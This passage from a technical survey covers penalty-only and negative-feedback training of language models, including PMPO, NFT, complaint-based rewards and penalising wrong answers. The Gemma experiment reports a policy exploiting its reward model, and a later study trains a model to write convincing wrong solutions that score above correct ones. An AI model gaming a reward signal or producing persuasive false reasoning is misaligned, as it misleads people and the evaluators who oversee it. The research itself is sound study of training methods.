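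DAPO's normalisation may have weakened the penalties further. If a share $r$ of the answers in a group is right, GRPO's formula gives the right answers an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-r)/r}$ and the wrong ones $-\sqrt{r/(1-r)}$. With one right answer in 16, these are 3.87 and −0.26. Under the plain rewards of Zhu and colleagues, the updates from right and wrong answers are equally strong on average. Under this normalisation, the update from right answers is $(1-r)/r$ times as strong as the update from wrong ones, which is 15 times in this example. If Wu and colleagues kept the normalisation when they masked the answers, as their description suggests, penalties on hard puzzles were weaker than rewards from the start of training.

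### Penalties without an answer checker

Zhu and colleagues point out that RLHF developers often subtract the batch average from a reward model's scores, so the sign of a response's reward depends only on whether the response scored above or below average. The same response can therefore have a positive reward in one batch and a negative reward in the next, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong whatever other answers the model writes.

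Suppose a response scores 1.0. In an early batch with an average of 0.4, its adjusted reward is +0.6. After the policy improves and the average rises to 1.5, the same response gets −0.5. Penalty-only training on these adjusted rewards would first ignore the response and later push it down, although nobody marked it as bad. It would always penalise responses that score below the batch average, even if every response was good.

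A fixed threshold avoids this, but an ordinary reward model doesn't provide one, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of its scores. The same is true of a reward model that contrasts bad examples with self-generated responses. The corrected classifier from positive-unlabelled learning is better suited, because it estimates the probability $p(y)$ that a response is good. A developer could use $p(y) - 1$, which is never positive, as the reward. As with right and wrong answers, subtracting 1 leaves the average update unchanged, so training with this penalty still aims to maximise $p(y)$.

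Such an update could even use complaints directly, without a reward model or any positive labels. Suppose users report a random tenth of the bad responses and never report a good one. If each reported response gets a reward of −1 and every other response gets 0, the average update points in the same direction as it would with perfect labels but is a tenth of the size. Training this way needs many more samples, and a KL penalty to keep the policy fluent.

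The calculation depends on conditions that are hard to meet in practice. The complaints have to be about the current policy's responses, so complaints about last year's model wouldn't work. And if users overlook some kinds of error, training will favour them, just as biased complaints distort a reward model.

### Subtracting bad responses from the reference model

*Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, from researchers at Google DeepMind, derives a penalty on bad responses that includes a term keeping the model close to a reference model. The method, preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (PMPO), trains the model to match the reference model with the bad responses filtered out.

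Let $b$ be the share of the reference model's responses that are bad, and $\mu$ the distribution of those bad responses. Leaving out the prompt, the distribution of good responses is

$$\pi_{\text{good}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - b\,\mu(y)}{1-b}.$$

The usual way to train a policy towards $\pi_{\text{good}}$ is to fine-tune it on good responses. But the formula expresses $\pi_{\text{good}}$ in terms of all responses and bad ones, so the fine-tuning objective becomes

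$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{good}}}[\log \pi_\theta] = \frac{b}{1-b}\left(\frac{1}{b}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\log \pi_\theta]\right).$$

Nothing on the right requires a response that someone has marked as good. The average over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. Replacing $1/b$ with an adjustable weight $\beta$ gives the reject-only version of PMPO, which maximises

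$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\log \pi_\theta(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The first term is gradient ascent on bad responses. The second is a KL penalty in the reversed direction, like the one Yao and colleagues used on ordinary text. The paper doesn't state the optimum, but setting the derivative to zero gives it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \mu(y)}{\beta - 1}.$$

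This works only if $\beta > 1$ and the numerator is never negative. For a response that is certainly bad, $\mu(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/b$, so $\beta$ must be at least $1/b$. When $\beta = 1/b$, the bad responses have zero probability and the good ones keep their relative probabilities. A larger $\beta$ leaves some probability on bad responses.

With a smaller $\beta$, there is no optimum, because the objective keeps rising as the probability of a bad response approaches zero. For example, if A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only C is bad, then $1/b = 5$. The last two rows of the table show where the probabilities end up if training continues indefinitely and each response has its own logit.

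| $\beta$ | A | B | C (bad) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | Some bad responses remain |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 | Exact filter |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | A gains at B's expense |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Only the likeliest response survives |

A small $\beta$ therefore fails in the same way as plain gradient ascent, because probability moves to the outputs that were already most likely and harmless alternatives disappear. In tests on simulated robots, the researchers tried values from 0 to 2 and found that learning from rejected actions alone required a $\beta$ above 1. They labelled the worse half of the actions as bad, which makes $1/b = 2$, the value they used by default.

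A single $\beta$ can't be exact for every prompt if the share of bad responses varies. The exact value is 5 when 20% of the responses are bad and 1.25 when 80% are. Using 5 for both would reduce the bad share on the worse prompt only from 80% to 75%, so the prompts that most need correction would change least. The derivation gives each prompt its own weight, but the researchers replaced these weights with a single number for simplicity.

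They also tested PMPO on Gemma 2B, a small pretrained Google language model, using 500,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses, a reward model ranked them, and the lower two counted as bad. With a large enough $\beta$, the reward rose even when the update used only the bad responses. It rose faster when the update used all four, but that version was also the quickest to exploit the reward model, and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, improved and then dropped.

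The Gemma test is the clearest case of a penalty-only update working in RLHF, but the human labels behind it were not all negative, because people had compared pairs of responses to train the reward model. Ranking also gives the method an advantage over complaints with a fixed meaning, which can only filter out the same faults. Each time the reference model is updated, the worse half of its new responses counts as bad, so the standard keeps rising.

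A robot experiment from the same paper comes closer to learning from negative labels plus unlabelled data. The robot had to stack objects, and the data were 140,000 recorded attempts from an earlier training run. A learned value function labelled the actions in the first 40,000 attempts as good or bad. Imitating all the attempts gave an average reward of 24, and adding extra weight on the good actions gave 26. Imitating all the attempts while penalising the bad actions gave 77, and using all three signals gave 93. The penalties worked so well because the researchers had arranged the data to contain many bad attempts that imitation alone would copy. The remaining attempts supplied the good behaviour, which can't be specified by penalties.

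### An implicit model of the wrong answers

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, start from the same split but build it into the policy. If a share $r$ of the old policy's answers to a question is right, the old policy is a mixture of a distribution of right answers and one of wrong answers:

$$\pi_{\text{old}} = r\,\pi^+ + (1-r)\,\pi^-.$$

The policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, is supposed to become $\pi^+$. Whatever $\pi_\theta$ currently is, the equation implies a matching model of the wrong answers,

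$$\pi_\theta^-(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y) - r\,\pi_\theta(y)}{1-r}.$$

Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) trains this *implicit negative policy*, $\pi_\theta^-$, by ordinary maximum likelihood on the wrong answers. Making a wrong answer more likely under $\pi_\theta^-$ makes it less likely under $\pi_\theta$. NFT computes $\pi_\theta^-$ from the policy's own probabilities, so it doesn't need a second network.

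In the example with A at 0.3, B at 0.2 and C at 0.5, half of the answers are right, so $r = 0.5$. The implicit negative policy starts out identical to the old policy, so it gives C a probability of 0.5. As training raises that probability to 1, the real policy's probability for C falls to 0. The loss then reaches a minimum, unlike the loss in gradient ascent.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on wrong answers alone makes the policy equal to $\pi^+$, which gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. This holds only if the implicit probabilities stay non-negative for every answer. A policy that always answers A also avoids C and has the same loss on wrong answers, but it implies a probability of −0.4 for A under $\pi_\theta^-$. Training on wrong answers alone can't detect this violation because A is never among them. In practice NFT also trains on right answers,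 which determines how to divide the probability between A and B.

At the start of an update, a wrong answer has a weight of $r/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the model's success rate on the question. The weight is 0.11 if the model gets the question right 10% of the time and 9 if it does so 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues then give hard questions more weight overall. With a suitable choice of question weights, the gradient is exactly GRPO's as long as the policy hasn't changed since it generated the answers. They also cap the penalty on wrong answers that become more likely during an update, because harsher penalties made the model worse.

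In their experiments, NFT roughly matched DAPO. On six mathematics benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 29.6% to 59.2%, compared with 59.9% for DAPO. Fine-tuning only on the model's own right answers reached 52.8%, so Chen and colleagues credit right answers with about 80% of the gain and wrong answers with 20%. The 20% measures what penalties add when combined with rewards, so it doesn't show what penalties can do alone. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on MATH, training on right answers alone also brought about 81% of PPO's gain, while training on wrong answers alone brought 93%.

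NFT requires an estimate of $r$, the share of right answers, which means counting them. The exact $\beta$ in PMPO and the correction in positive-unlabelled learning likewise depend on the share of bad responses. A developer who has only complaints doesn't know these shares, even though none of the three methods requires knowing which individual responses are good.

### Which wrong answers are worth penalising

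An answer with the wrong conclusion can still contain a lot of sound reasoning. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, showed this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B to imitate 19,000 long, wrong answers by DeepSeek-R1 rather than penalising them. The model solved 41.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, compared with 10.0% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. A model trained to imitate the same number of right answers solved 52.8%.

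Penalising every token of a wrong answer also penalises any useful steps in it, such as checking a result or trying another approach. With enough samples, a step that leads to a wrong answer 30% of the time still gains probability relative to one that does so 60% of the time, because it is penalised half as often. With only eight samples per problem, a good step can easily appear mostly in wrong answers.

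Yang and colleagues split each wrong answer into steps and had two models judge every step. If both judged a step correct, training reduced its penalty or rewarded it. They report that this beat DPO and an offline version of GRPO on difficult mathematics and coding tests. However, the method is no longer penalty-only when it rewards steps, and it depends on judges that can recognise good reasoning.

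More recent work tries to create better wrong answers instead. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write convincing solutions that reach the wrong result. They used GRPO with the usual reward reversed, so well-formatted wrong answers earned the most, plus a bonus if a reward model and a judge rated their reasoning highly. They penalised badly formatted answers so that the model couldn't earn the reward by writing gibberish. In one example, the reward model scored a convincing wrong solution 3.34, the correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong answer −3.13.

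They then used these solutions as the rejected responses in DPO, with the target model's own right answers as the chosen ones. This improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by an average of 2.03% after it had already been through reinforcement learning. Of the sources of wrong answers they compared, only this one helped all three models they tested. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models learn more from near misses than from obvious errors.

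The most informative wrong answers may also be the riskiest to use without right ones. In the results on likelihood displacement, pairs of similar responses did the most damage because making one less likely also made the other less likely. A convincing false proof is designed to resemble a correct one, so penalising it could make the correct proof less likely too. DPO at least trains the model towards the correct solution at the same time, while a penalty-only method would have nothing to counteract this effect.
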